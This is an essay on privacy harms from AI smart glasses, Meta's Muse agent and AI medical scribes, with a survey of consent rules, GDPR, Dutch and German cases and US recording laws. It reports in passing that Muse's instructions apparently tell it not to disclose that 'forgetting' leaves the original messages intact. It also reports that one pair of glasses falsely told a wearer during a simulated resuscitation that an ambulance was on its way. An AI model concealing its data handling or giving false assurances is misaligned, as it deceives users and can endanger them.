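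HateAid has an interest in these results, because its *Big Brother is watching* calls for a ban on selling one model of the glasses in Germany. But other evidence is consistent with them. In an American survey, *2026 Smart Glasses Market Report and Adoption Statistics* (2026), only 20% of adults were very confident that they could recognise smart glasses. According to PPC Land (2026), Hamburg's data protection regulator took a pair apart and found that people nearby usually can't tell when the glasses are recording, often because the recording light is too dim to notice.

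Wearers have doubts about the light too. *Mind the Gap* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 232 current or potential wearers and 293 bystanders in mainland China about six situations, including a street, a hospital and a gym. Only 41.3% of the bystanders and 35.3% of the wearers thought the light was sufficient. Common complaints were that it is too small, can't be seen in bright surroundings and isn't understood by people unfamiliar with the glasses. The respondents were mostly graduates, and the researchers had just shown them photographs of the light and explained it, so people who pass a wearer in the street will usually know less about it.

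An indicator light gives blind bystanders no notice. Their complaint is the title of a 2022 study of bystanders with visual impairments, *If sighted people know, I should be able to know*.

A bystander who notices the light still has to act on it. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group noyb, told Soares that they would have to walk up to the wearer and ask them to delete the footage. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, more bystanders said they would avoid the camera (52% to 80%, depending on the situation) than ask the wearer to stop (26% to 51%). In most situations, 10% to 15% would accept the recording, but at work 35% would. People probably dislike being recorded just as much in a meeting but find it harder to object in front of colleagues, so a wearer shouldn't take their silence for agreement.

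Most wearers probably care about this. Bhardwaj and colleagues (CHI 2024) interviewed wearers, and according to Wang and colleagues' summary, many considered bystanders but faced practical constraints. Someone filming a bike ride through a crowded park can't stop to ask everyone. However, nearly a quarter of American owners don't tell people when they are recording, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026). In the Chinese survey, wearers who were more familiar with the glasses worried less about privacy, while bystanders worried about as much however familiar they were with them.

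A refusal may also come too late. The pictures that Meta's assistant takes to answer questions never appear in the camera roll, so a wearer could in good faith show a bystander a camera roll with no photo of them while Meta still had one. If Meta then used the picture for training, the bystander would struggle to find out. Theresia Crone, an activist and law student, told Soares that it is currently very hard to prove that a company has trained AI on someone's data.

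CIVICUS Lens' *Smart glasses are covert recording devices* (2026) mentions a French investigation into videos of women filmed without their knowledge. Techwalla's *Smart Glasses Privacy Concerns* describes a similar case, first reported by the BBC. A woman known as Alice learned that a stranger had filmed her with his smart glasses only when a friend sent her the video, which by then had more than 40,000 views. When she asked the man to take it down, he said he would do so for a fee.

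### Asking everyone in a café

Suppose every bystander did know about the recording and had time to answer. A wearer who wanted to film a whole room would still rarely get everyone's agreement. If each person agrees with probability p, and their answers are independent, two people both agree with probability p × p, three with probability p × p × p, and so on. For n people,

P(all agree) = pⁿ

With 20 people in a café and p = 0.9, the chance that everyone agrees is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. So even if nine in ten people were happy to be filmed, the wearer would get unanimous agreement in only about one café in eight. To have an even chance, p would have to be nearly 0.97.

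Real answers aren't independent, because friends at the same table tend to think alike and people copy one another. This raises the chance that all 20 consent, up to a maximum of 90% if they always give the same answer. But p = 0.9 is high for strangers. In a phone survey of 1,164 people for Bitkom (2026), a German industry association, 76% did not want other people's smart glasses to record them. If only the other 24% would agree, the chance that two strangers both say yes is below 6%. However, some people who object in a survey might well agree if a friend asked.

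The calculation also assumes that the wearer must record everyone or no one. On average, 2 of the 20 people would refuse, and glasses that could leave them out of the recording would not need everyone to agree.

### Louder signals and blurred faces

The simplest remedy is a signal that is harder to miss. Wang and colleagues asked both groups which additional kinds of notice they would prefer, and respondents could choose more than one:

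| Kind of notice | Bystanders | Wearers |
|---|---|---|
| A sound | 71.7% | 58.6% |
| A more visible light or similar signal | 60.8% | 47.4% |
| A message to nearby phones | 41.3% | 24.6% |
| The wearer tells people | 34.5% | 59.7% |

A sound would reach blind people and anyone facing the other way. But it would interrupt a conversation every time the wearer took a picture, and on a busy train nobody would know whose glasses had made it. In a second study, Wang and colleagues had ten pairs, each with a researcher or designer and an experienced user, evaluate twelve protective technologies. They found that signals clear enough to inform bystanders inevitably disrupt social situations. Wearers would rather tell people themselves, which is more polite but doesn't protect bystanders if the wearer chooses not to tell them.

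The legal scholar Zahra Takhshid uses the term "privacy frictions" for features designed to make a wearable AI less seamless, so that people nearby have some warning. A phone has this friction because someone has to hold it up to record. Glasses could require a similar gesture, but this would remove much of the reason for wearing them, and it wouldn't work for a blind person who needs continuous warnings of hazards. HateAid wants makers to mark the cameras in a distinctive colour and protect the marking from tampering. This would make the glasses only a little less stylish, but it would show people only that the glasses can record, not whether they are recording.

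Any signal also has to work even when the wearer tries to hide it. TechRadar's *Testing confirms Meta Glasses' new firmware fixes the 'covering the light' exploit* reports that Meta has blocked one trick for recording with the light covered. The fix doesn't make the light easier to see in sunshine.

Some inventors have tried to let bystanders refuse to be filmed without speaking to anyone. Wang and colleagues describe FacePET, a device that shines infrared light to blind cameras, and systems such as I-Pic that broadcast a person's preference to nearby devices. FacePET users have to carry special equipment in case they meet someone wearing camera glasses. Broadcasting a preference is more practical, but only if every manufacturer respects it, and none currently has to. Meanwhile, people have improvised, and Hong (2026), in *People are going to extreme lengths to stop themselves from being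 filmed*, mentions jokes about singing Disney songs, presumably so that a copyright claim would get the video removed.

Automatic blurring requires no action from bystanders. One experimental system, BystandAR, uses the wearer's eye movements and the direction of sounds to work out whom the wearer is interacting with, and treats everyone else as a bystander. Blurring strangers by default amounts to assuming they would refuse, which is sensible when nobody can ask them. But bystanders can't see the blurring happen, so it gives them no more reason to trust the glasses. The company also still receives their faces unless the glasses blur the image before uploading it. And blurring would not hide Ana from mutual friends, who would recognise her coat or her voice.

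A filter could do something similar for sound by keeping the wearer's voice and discarding everyone else's. This would work well for dictating a message or asking for directions, but not for translating what a shopkeeper says, because the AI needs to hear the shopkeeper.

Since no single remedy works everywhere, Wang and colleagues would vary them by place. The glasses would give a simple notice in public spaces, people would agree on terms in meetings, and protection would be automatic in sensitive places such as gyms. That seems right, though glasses would need to do some sensing to detect that they are in a changing room before they could switch themselves off.

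### People can see you anyway

The obvious objection is that requiring consent from people who are not users is too demanding. Anyone in the café can look at the other customers, overhear them and remember what they said, and nobody thinks they need permission. It may seem odd to require someone who does the same with smart glasses to get consent.

Part of the answer is the reciprocity that Nissenbaum found missing from video surveillance. Tom Sulston of the Australian group Digital Rights Watch told CIVICUS Lens that people who see a phone or ordinary camera pointing at them can walk away, behave differently or ask the person holding it to stop. A bystander who mistakes camera glasses for ordinary glasses can do none of these things.

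Human memory is also vague and difficult to copy. The man who filmed Alice could have described her to 40,000 people, and hardly any would have recognised her. An analysis of 350 public Instagram videos from 2023 to 2026 found a shift towards discreet recording from the wearer's point of view (University of Sydney, 2026). Men who approach women in this way often ask for a social media handle because it seems less pushy than asking for a phone number. If one of them posts the video, commenters may be able to find the woman's name and location.

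The objection is still right about some uses. Glasses that warn a blind person about a scooter and discard the image within seconds collect less information about passers-by than an observant stranger does. Asking everyone on the pavement for consent would make the glasses useless and protect almost nobody. The case for consent is stronger when a device keeps the image, lets someone search it or attaches a name to a face, because a person can't do these things just by looking.

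### A page for Ana

Unlike bystanders, contacts sent their messages deliberately, though to a person rather than to AI. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) examined the internal instructions of Meta's agent and found that Muse keeps pages about its user and the people in the user's life, including people who have never used Muse. It updates the pages hourly from chats with the user and the messages and emails it has read. They record how the user met each person, what interests they share, what they have argued about, and the "tensions and alliances" in their social group. WIRED made similar findings, and Tech Times' *Meta's Muse AI Has a 'Page' for Everyone in Your Life* (2026) adds that the instructions call for ways to strengthen the user's relationships.

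Meta did not dispute TIME's findings. Its spokesperson said Muse remembers what matters to users, "including information about others that you choose to share", to be helpful. Users can read the pages in Muse's file browser and tell Muse to forget things. Meta also says it doesn't share the data with other people's agents. But Muse sends Meta general lessons, such as when its reminders work best, after removing names and other identifying details.

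Only the user has these controls, so Ana can't use them. Nobody tells her that the page exists or asks whether she minds, and Krištopaitytė (2026) reports in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* that there is no way to opt out. Ana could ask her friends to make Muse forget her, but first she would have to find out which of them use it. If five do, there may be five pages about her, each drawn from different messages. Even a friend who agreed to help might not remove everything. TIME found that telling Muse to forget something doesn't necessarily erase the original message, and that Muse's instructions appear to tell it not to mention this.

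Meta openly says that it collects data on non-users, at least for its products in general. Meta's *Privacy Policy* (2026), which the company updated in July to add details about AI agents, says that if people don't use Meta's products, their information "might still be collected", for instance when someone else uploads an address book. Meta also says that it infers things about people from what others do. According to EFF, an American digital rights group, Meta had already admitted in 2018 that it collected non-users' contact details and browsing history. But Ana has no particular reason to read the privacy policy of a service she doesn't use, so publishing the policy hardly counts as telling her.

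Perhaps the user can agree on Ana's behalf. Ana chose to send the messages, and she must expect the user to keep them, search them and sometimes mention them to a partner. People have long kept diaries about their friends without asking, and on this view a page in Muse is just a better diary.

But a diary doesn't update itself every hour on a company's computers. The user is also poorly placed to decide for Ana, because the user gets the help while she bears much of the risk. A parent can consent for a child because the parent has a duty to look after the child's interests, but someone rearranging a dinner has no such duty to a friend. The user can reasonably assume only that Ana accepts the uses she would expect, which include reading her message to find a free evening but probably not keeping a page about her quarrels.

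An assistant could ask a user's contacts for consent because it has their addresses, whereas smart glasses can't ask a stranger. It could also leave out anyone who refused. If a user had 200 contacts and each independently had a 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them would agree is less than one in a billion, but the assistant could still work with the 180 or so who did. Group conversations would be awkward, since one person's refusal might affect a message that ten people wrote together.

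The number of requests would be a bigger nuisance. Ana might get one from the agent of every friend who had one, and would soon click through the requests as carelessly as people do with cookie banners. A shared register of refusals would spare her this, but someone would have to store data about the people who had refused to have their data kept. Wang and colleagues found a similar trade-off with technologies that make recordings traceable, because people have to identify themselves to use them.

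### What other people's data reveal

Even if every friend deleted Ana's page, a company could still learn about her from people who resemble her. Suppose it wants to know how much she is likely to spend on a holiday, and her sister has connected her bank account to an assistant. Let X be the sister's spending and Y Ana's, each rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If the two are jointly normal with correlation r, then

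Y = rX + √(1 − r²) Z

where Z is a standard normal variable independent of X. It stands for everything about Ana's spending that her sister's doesn't reveal. Before the company knows X, its uncertainty about Ana is the whole variance of Y, which is r² + (1 − r²) = 1. Once it knows X, the first term is a fixed number and only the second is uncertain, so

Var(Y | X) = 1 − r²

If r = 0.8, the variance falls to 36% of what it was, although Ana has disclosed nothing. A correlation of 0.8 is very high, even for sisters. A correlation of 0.3 is more plausible for many traits of two friends, and it leaves 91% of the variance.

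However, a company with many users can combine several weaker clues. If the spending of Ana and ten friends has a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of them, one friend's data leave 75% of the variance in Ana's spending unexplained, and data from all ten leave about 55%. Ana's refusal to share her own data therefore protects her less as more of her friends agree to share theirs.

When one person's decision to share data affects somebody who had no part in it, economists call the effect a data externality. *Privacy and Personal Data Collection with Information Externalities* (Choi, Jeon and Kim, 2019) models a market in which a company needs everyone's consent and people fully understand what they are agreeing to. The company still collects too much data, because each person weighs their own loss of privacy and ignores what their data reveal about others. Better-informed consent can't correct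 this, since people in the model are already perfectly informed.

The effect can also lower the price of data. In *Too Much Data* (2022), Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues show that people have less reason to protect their own data once other people's data has revealed much of the same information, so they will sell it for less. *The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2022) likewise finds that the externality can reduce what a company has to pay. These are theoretical models, and they don't show how much a product like Muse could infer about Ana, which would vary a great deal by subject. Her sister's spending might predict Ana's fairly well, but it would reveal almost nothing about the day of Ana's treatment.

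### Patients who can say no

A patient is the best placed of the three to give real consent, because the doctor is in the room, can explain the scribe before turning it on and can turn it off. But the patient's answer depends heavily on the explanation. *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues, 2025) studied 18 clinicians and 103 patients with experience of AI scribes at a large academic health centre in New York. After getting basic information about the tool, 81.6% of the patients agreed to it, but the share fell to 55.3% when they also learned about its AI features, how it stored data and which companies were involved.

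The number of patients who agreed fell by about a third, from 84 to 57, once they knew more. The patients were answering a paid survey rather than sitting in front of a doctor, and most had a college education. The researchers do not claim to have shown cause and effect. Still, the details they added were ones patients cared about. Nearly all said that how the audio was used, where it went and who had access to it mattered to their decision.

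Patients refuse far less often in practice. Lawrence and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 2.5 million uses of AI scribes at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health provider. Fewer than 0.5% of patients refused when clinics used standard notices, such as a sign or a spoken explanation. Patients may care less about data storage when they want medical help, or a sign may tell them too little to worry them. They may also find it hard to say no to their doctor face to face, as one of the New York doctors suggested.

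One doctor called explaining the scribe a waste of time when every second of a visit counts. Many of the clinicians couldn't have told their patients how the supplier stored the data, because they didn't know. A patient suggested that the front desk ask for consent instead, to take some of the pressure off. Lawrence and colleagues recommend informing patients before the visit and asking again just before it starts. They would also consider letting patients accept the scribe for routine appointments and refuse it for others, such as mental health assessments.

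Such a choice would be valuable because patients who don't feel able to refuse may instead withhold information from the doctor as well as the AI. In the survey, 35.0% said they would be more likely to censor themselves about mental health if the scribe was on, 40.8% about sexual health and 51.5% about illegal activity.

Refusing is at least easy to carry out, since the doctor can type the notes as before. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a review of legal and ethical questions, holds that patients who refuse an AI should not face unjustified delay or worse care when there is a reasonable alternative. In *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations*, some respondents opposed the technology under any circumstances. The researchers want clinics to renew consent over time instead of relying on one signature.

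Junior doctors interviewed for *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation* pointed out that some people on a ward, such as those with dementia or delirium, may be unable to consent. A patient also can't consent for the people she talks about. If she tells the doctor about her husband's drinking, the scribe records that too, and asking for his consent would mean telling him what she had said.

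## Rules that do not depend on consent

A husband whose drinking comes up at his wife's medical appointment has no chance to refuse the AI scribe. But a law could stop the supplier from keeping what the scribe recorded about him, whatever his wife had agreed to. Such rules protect people even if they never notice a device or read a policy. They vary widely in how much they would restrict an AI that takes in a wide range of data.

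| Kind of rule | Who must act | What an AI with wide input could still do | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on makers | The device maker and the AI company | Sense its surroundings, if people nearby can tell and the company has a legal ground | Data protection regulators |
| Limits on use without consent | The AI company | Use data to answer the user, but perhaps not to train models | Data protection regulators, often after a complaint |
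| Sales bans | Makers and shops | Read inboxes and accounts, and sense through other devices | Courts and market regulators |
| Place bans | Wearers and staff | Anything, somewhere else | Venues and transport operators |
| Recording laws | Whoever makes the recording | Record people who agree, and often film without sound | Prosecutors and people who sue |
| Strict necessity | The AI company | Take in whatever the requested service needs | In Maryland, the attorney general |
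| Duties of loyalty | The AI company | Take in nearly everything, but not use it against the user | Varies between proposals |

### What makers owe to bystanders

According to the EDPB, the GDPR's exemption for personal use covers people who use smart glasses to share a video with one friend or to translate in private. Someone who wears them for work or political activity isn't exempt, so they become a controller and have to tell people about the recording. Criminal law may apply in either case.

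It is less clear how far the exemption applies in public. The board cites a 2014 judgment about František Ryneš, a Czech man whose home security camera also filmed the street. The EU's highest court held that this was not purely personal, although he had put up the camera to protect his family. *Smart Glasses and the GDPR* (Krempl, 2026) reports that Hamburg's regulator is similarly strict about glasses, and considers that wearers lose the exemption if they film uninvolved people or let Meta train its AI on their recordings. A wearer could therefore take on legal duties to strangers by leaving on the setting that allows this training.

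The EDPB says the companies that make the glasses or run the AI shouldn't rely on wearers to meet the companies' duties. If a company could hand the job of informing bystanders to a wearer who is exempt, nobody would have to do it. The wearer also probably doesn't know which servers will process the image, and so can't tell a bystander.

Meta publicly places more responsibility on the wearer. Its spokesperson, quoted in LexisNexis' *Privacy Concerns about Smart Glasses Catch Legislators’ Eyes* (2026), said that its terms make users responsible for obeying the law and that the recording light makes it "unequivocally clear" when the glasses are capturing something. But the company can still have duties of its own, even when the wearer has them too.

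The board wants warnings that people can't easily miss or switch off, such as brighter lights, sounds and distinctive frames. SmarterArticles' *Smart Glasses Film Strangers* (2026) quotes a further demand that the glasses be unable to record while the light is covered. Glasses on sale often don't meet this demand. *The Dutch data protection authority's tests of six AI camera glasses* (2026) reports that in the September and October tests, five of the six pairs kept recording after the testers covered the light. Only one pair had a light that stood out from a distance in everyday conditions. The regulator did not name the brands, so buyers can't use the results to choose a pair.

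The EDPB's statement isn't binding. Rijo (2026), in *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers*, notes that the statement names no manufacturer and that the board calls it preliminary. The GDPR behind it is binding, and national regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover for serious breaches. But a duty to warn people mostly makes wide sensing more visible. A company with a legal ground for recording could fit an excellent warning light and still record as much as before.

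### Legitimate interest

Consent is unlikely to be that ground. According to Rijo, the board considers consent difficult to get from non-users. SmarterArticles quotes the board as saying that consent obtained after the recording is invalid, so it would not be enough to film a café first and ask the customers later.

Companies that can't get consent usually turn to legitimate interest, another of the GDPR's legal grounds. The EDPB has set out a three-step test for AI models (Euronews, 2024). The company must identify its interest, show that it needs to process the data to pursue that interest, and show that the rights of the people concerned don't outweigh the interest, taking into account what those people could reasonably expect.

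Suppose the company behind an assistant applied this test to Ana. Helping a user move a dinner is a legitimate interest, the assistant needs her address to do it, and she would expect a friend to use her address for this. But keeping a page about her quarrels fails the second step, because the assistant can move the dinner without it, and probably fails the third, because Ana would hardly expect it. Supporters of confinement would recognise the second step as their own rule, and the third is close to Nissenbaum's question about the norms of a setting.

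The GDPR gives information about her illness extra protection because it treats health information as a special category. A company that handles it needs a further justification, such as explicit consent, on top of a legitimate interest.

For smart glasses, the EDPB distinguishes between the service the wearer asked for and everything else. It says a legitimate interest would be "particularly difficult to demonstrate" for AI training, because bystanders who don't know about the recording can't expect a company to train on it. This doesn't prohibit such training. In July 2026 the board adopted guidelines on collecting web pages for AI training, and the law firm Reed Smith concludes that safeguards such as filtering, opt-out tools and replacing names with codes make a company's case much stronger. By the same logic, Meta might have a better case if its glasses blurred strangers' faces before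 uploading footage, but it would still have to explain how people could object to a recording they hadn't noticed.

The EU may soon make AI training easier to justify. In October the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, agreed its position on a reform of the GDPR. Soares reports that the Council's text would explicitly recognise legitimate interest as a ground for AI training. The Council removed the unconditional right to object that the European Commission had proposed alongside this. People would have only the ordinary right to object in Article 21, which sometimes lets a company continue if it has compelling reasons.

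The reform wasn't law in early December 2026. The Council and the European Parliament have to agree on the same text, so the unconditional right could return. *EU EDPB tightens IoT data collection clause*, from the IoT M2M Council, an industry group, reports that the EDPB wants an absolute right to object to training and wants companies to honour automatic refusal signals.

The difference between the two rights could matter a lot to Ana. Under an unconditional right, she could make the company stop training on her messages by writing one sentence. Under the Council's version, she might have to explain why her situation deserves an exception, which could mean telling the company about her illness. The difference is smaller for a bystander, because the first hurdle, as Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of HateAid told Soares, is knowing that someone has filmed you. A ban on training on bystanders' data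 would protect people who never find out, and Ireland's regulator has already obtained something like it for private messages.

### The Amsterdam case

Campaigners who doubt that regulators can control what companies do with recordings have asked courts to stop the sale of Meta's AI glasses. In the Netherlands, the consumers' association Consumentenbond and two foundations, Offlimits and The Firewall, are suing Meta and EssilorLuxottica, which owns Ray-Ban. An Amsterdam court heard the case on 26 November and should rule by 24 December. The foundations rely on Dutch criminal laws against photographing and filming people without their consent (Darroch, 2026, *Privacy campaigners to ask court to ban sale of Meta AI glasses*).

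Meta replied that it didn't design the glasses for secret filming, that it can't be held responsible for misuse, and that a ban was a matter for politicians or the regulator, according to Gore-Langton (2026), in *Meta could face Dutch ban on camera glasses over secret filming*. The Dutch cabinet said in September that it saw no reason for a general ban, and the regulator has said that an outright ban is not the solution. These positions give the court a reason for caution, though a judge who finds that a product breaks an existing law isn't making new policy.

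Whether secret filming counts as misuse depends on the design of the glasses. Most of the blame falls on the wearer if they have to tamper with the glasses to film secretly, but the maker bears more of the blame if people nearby can't see the recording light in ordinary daylight even when nobody has tampered with it. Meta told the court that nobody can use the glasses for facial recognition, but The Firewall's *Meta-bril herkent gezichten, ondanks wat Meta de rechter vertelt* says they can, fairly easily.

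According to Soares, the claimants have also asked for two measures short of a ban. One is changes to glasses people already own, and the other is an order against training AI on recordings of people in the Netherlands. Under that order, the glasses could still take photos, translate and describe a menu, but the use that bystanders are least likely to expect would end. The order would be harder to check than a ban, since an outsider can see whether a shop sells the glasses but can't see what Meta puts in a training dataset.

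### German law on hidden cameras

Germany bans devices whose design makes them especially suited to covert recording. In 2017 the Federal Network Agency, which supervises the market, used an earlier version of this law against My Friend Cayla, a talking doll with a hidden microphone, and told parents to destroy it. But the agency considers that camera glasses with an indicator light don't meet the conditions for a ban.

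The Bundesrat, which represents the German state governments, wants to extend the law to any device technically able to record unnoticed. This would close the loophole for devices with a recording light that nobody sees. But read literally, it could also cover a phone in a shirt pocket, so the drafters would have to specify how glasses differ. The proposal is a comment on a government bill and may not be adopted.

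The Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv) announced a more modest suit against Ray-Ban on 24 November. It argues that the online shop should tell buyers before they pay that they may be legally responsible for data the glasses collect about others. If the vzbv wins, Ray-Ban could comply by adding a paragraph to its checkout page. The vzbv has also started proceedings against Meta over misleading advertising and the small white light. Those proceedings could matter more to bystanders, because buyers who are warned about their legal responsibility may still wear the same glasses.

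### Advice and house rules

On 19 November the Dutch regulator advised consumers not to buy AI camera glasses for general use for now, and urged cafés and festivals to ban them in their house rules. Privacy was only one of its reasons. In a simulated emergency, a wearer asked one pair for help with resuscitation, and it repeatedly said an ambulance was coming when nobody had called one, according to Hart van Nederland's *AP waarschuwt gebruikers voor gevaren van AI-camerabrillen* (2026). Several pairs had a security flaw that let someone nearby take control of them without logging in. Another pair sent data to China although its privacy statement named Singapore.

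The regulator's advice is not binding, but shops and venues can act on it without a new law. Gore-Langton reports that several Dutch music venues now ban the glasses, after a man filmed women by the toilets at a Rotterdam festival in 2025. The optician chain Hans Anders stopped selling Meta's glasses in October, before the regulator gave its advice.

On 2 September, Hamburg's state parliament also adopted a motion calling for a ban on smart glasses in swimming pools and on public transport. The motion doesn't by itself make wearing them on a bus illegal. A ban is easier to justify and enforce in pools, where people are barely dressed, staff already watch the water, and few swimmers need a camera. On a bus, a blind passenger may need the glasses to find a seat, and the driver can't inspect every pair of frames.

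Staff would often struggle to recognise the glasses. Apps such as Nearby Glasses can help by scanning for the Bluetooth signals of known manufacturers, but they miss unlisted brands, may misidentify a virtual reality headset as glasses, and can't detect whether anyone is recording.

None of these bans would affect the agent that reads Ana's email. They target devices that a stranger can see, or ought to be able to see, and outsiders can't see an assistant that has access to ten years of messages.

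### American recording laws

American laws on recording conversations do refer to consent, but they put the burden on the person recording and treat silence as a refusal. Under federal law and in most states, a participant may record a conversation without telling the others. About a dozen states, including California, generally require everyone to agree if the speakers can expect privacy.

Legislators wrote these laws with telephones and hidden microphones in mind, and an always-on device fits them badly. Suppose the user wears recording glasses to dinner with Ana:

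- In a one-party state, the user's own agreement is enough to record what the two of them say.
- In California, Ana would have to agree too if she could reasonably expect the conversation to be private. At a crowded table, a court might decide that she couldn't.
- If the microphone at home picks up the flatmate's phone call, neither person on the call has agreed to anything. The recording may then be illegal even under the one-party rule, because the user isn't part of the conversation.

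A rule that lets people record conversations they take part in looks permissive for a phone, but it is much stricter for a microphone that runs all day, because the owner takes part in only some of what it picks up. It is also unclear who made the recording if the user switched the microphone on in March and the company's software selects what to transcribe in November. Deleting the audio afterwards may not help, because some recording laws also cover listening in.

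In California, someone whose private conversation was illegally recorded can sue for $5,000 or three times their losses, whichever is greater, but they have to discover the recording first. Laws like this one also deal mainly with sound, so glasses that film without recording sound may not be covered.

Two bills would have brought wearable devices into this framework more clearly. One of them, California's SB 1130, would make it a crime to use a wearable device to record someone without explicit consent in a place of business where that person can reasonably expect privacy. It would also ban disabling a recording light and selling the means to do so. SmarterArticles reports that a hobbyist charged $60 in 2025 to disable the light on Meta's glasses. The bill was still before the legislature in April 2026.

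Louisiana's HB 410, which had passed the state's House by then, is less strict. It would require a person taking part in a private conversation to notify the others before recording it on a portable device, but not to get their agreement. The bill exempts people recording in their own homes, so a user who had Ana round for dinner could record her without telling her. LexisNexis counted at least ten states that considered bills on smart glasses in 2026. Most of the bills concerned schools, including one that Utah enacted.

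### Bartone v. Meta

Barnes & Thornburg's *Smart Glasses and Privacy* (2026) describes a federal lawsuit that Gina Bartone and Mateo Canu filed in California against Meta and Luxottica of America on 4 March 2026. They allege that slogans such as "designed for privacy, controlled by you" misled buyers, because contractors in Kenya were reviewing footage from Meta's smart glasses. Meta answers that its terms disclose the use of contractors, that footage stays on the device unless the user shares it, and that it takes steps to reduce identifying details. As of April, the court had not ruled on the merits.

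The complaint describes a man who left his glasses on a bedside table, where they recorded his partner changing her clothes without her knowledge, and the footage went to the contractors. The plaintiffs seek to represent everyone in the United States who bought the glasses, and their claims are for false advertising, fraud and breach of contract. Someone in the partner's position has no such claim if she didn't buy the glasses or read their advertising slogans. Buyers could win damages and more honest advertising, but neither would directly help her. An order changing how the glasses work, which the plaintiffs also want, would help her more.

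### Strict necessity in Maryland

Most American privacy laws let a company collect sensitive information once a person agrees. Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act, in force since October 2025, removes that option. A company may collect or use sensitive data, including health data, only if strictly necessary for a specific product or service the person has requested. It may not sell such data at all. For other personal data, the standard is what is reasonably necessary and proportionate.

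In the demonstration with the blood pressure reading, the assistant could still answer the patient's question, but it couldn't pass the conversation to a drug-advertising platform, even if the patient had clicked "agree". Training is harder to classify. The law allows what a company needs to "provide or maintain" the service, and a company might argue that maintaining an assistant means training it on real conversations. A regulator could reply that the model gave the patient a good answer without having been trained on that conversation.

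How strict Maryland's rule is depends on what counts as a specific service. If "help with my life" qualifies, the rule has the same loophole as data minimisation in Europe. If the service is rescheduling one dinner, the rule comes close to the confinement that Kochar and colleagues want. The word "specific" supports the narrower reading, but a company that sells a general assistant will surely argue for the broader one.

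The rule is oddly strict about contacts, because the request has to come from the person the data are about, and Ana hasn't requested anything. Read literally, the rule would stop the company from processing her message about her treatment even to remind the user of it. It would also stop an email provider from delivering the message, so regulators are unlikely to read the law that way. They might instead allow the uses a sender would expect and forbid the rest, which would in effect restore the legitimate-interest test.

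The state's attorney general enforces the act, which gives individuals no right to sue. This protects companies from many small claims, but it leaves one office to work out what thousands of services strictly need.

### Loyalty to whom?

A doctor may know almost everything about a patient but must not use it against them. The law professor Jack Balkin argues that companies holding people's data should have similar duties. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog developed this into a duty of loyalty, which would forbid companies to design products or process data in ways that conflict with the best interests of people who trust them. Solove includes loyalty among the duties he thinks should still apply after someone clicks "agree".

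Loyalty is the rule that best suits supporters of wide input. An assistant could read the whole inbox, as long as it used what it learned for the user's benefit. It couldn't steer the user to a restaurant in return for a fee to Meta. If the user asked for the cheapest flight, it couldn't recommend a more expensive one just because emails about investments suggested they could afford it.

Two other law professors, Lina Khan and David Pozen, doubt that such a duty could work for companies like Meta. Directors already owe duties to shareholders, and an advertising-funded company profits when users do things that aren't in their own interests. Khan and Pozen also worry that a vague duty would make the business look respectable and reduce pressure on lawmakers to change it.

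Disloyalty is also hard for users to detect, because someone who gets one restaurant suggestion can't see what the agent would have suggested without the fee. A regulator could test for this by sending an agent the same request from accounts that differ only in their personal data, as Priyanshu and colleagues did with flights. Forbidding the fee would be even simpler, since payments, unlike motives, leave a record.

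A duty of loyalty protects Ana least, because the company owes it to the user, whose interests may be opposed to hers. If she owed the user money and they had fallen out over it, a perfectly loyal assistant might use her messages to work out when she would be too tired from treatment to argue, and demand repayment that day. To prevent this, the law would also have to give the company some duty to the people whose messages are in the inbox, and specify whose interests come first.

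### Disabled users, lost services and early rules

The main objection to sales and place bans is that they would take useful devices from the people who need them most. Specialised aids for blind people usually cost far more than mass-market glasses, which are cheap partly because so many people buy them. If a court stopped general sales but exempted disabled buyers, there might be too few customers for anyone to make the product.

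An exception for assistive use can still help a lot. The Bundesrat would preserve such use under its wider ban, and the Dutch regulator's advice concerns general-purpose glasses. But a blind swimmer shouldn't have to prove a disability to every pool attendant. A narrower rule could apply to what the glasses do. A pool might admit any pair locked in a mode that describes the surroundings aloud and saves nothing, if the frame clearly showed which mode was on. Sighted wearers could use the same mode, so nobody would need a medical certificate. The maker would have to build this mode first, and it has little reason to unless some places require it.

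Strict rules could also deprive people of services such as live translation. The EDPB's doubts are about uses that go beyond what the wearer asked for, so its position may still allow such services. The main loss would probably come later, because glasses trained without street footage may be worse at detecting a scooter on the pavement, which would be dangerous for a blind wearer. Makers could film with paid volunteers instead, though this would be slower and would cover fewer streets.

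Recording can also protect people. An expert report for the EDPB found that wearers sometimes use smart glasses to gather evidence. Someone facing a threatening landlord, for example, may have no safe way to ask for permission. Louisiana's bill exempts recordings that preserve evidence for legal proceedings, as well as filming of the police and public meetings. The Louisiana Press Association still opposes the bill because it could hinder reporting. A reporter often can't know whether a conversation will become evidence until it is over.

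The last objection is that lawmakers may fix the rules before anyone knows what people will come to accept. Recording laws show how this can happen. In California, decisions about telephones and hidden microphones now determine what audio smart glasses may record. Singapore has so far avoided special rules for such devices. Its government told parliament in May that the same rules apply to photography and recording whatever the device looks like. This keeps the law flexible, but it assumes that people can tell when someone is recording them, and it leaves companies free to shift norms gradually, as Diamantis predicts they will.

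Lawmakers can restrict a product only until its maker fixes a particular fault. ioplus' *Consumer Association warns* (2026) reports that the Consumentenbond wants a European ban on Meta's glasses "in their current form", and the Dutch regulator's advice is only "for now". A ban on glasses that keep recording when someone covers the light would have applied to only five of the six pairs tested. Fixing a design also costs less before the product reaches the shops. South Korea's privacy regulator met Samsung in July, before the company had released its AI glasses, to discuss a light or sound that people nearby would notice.
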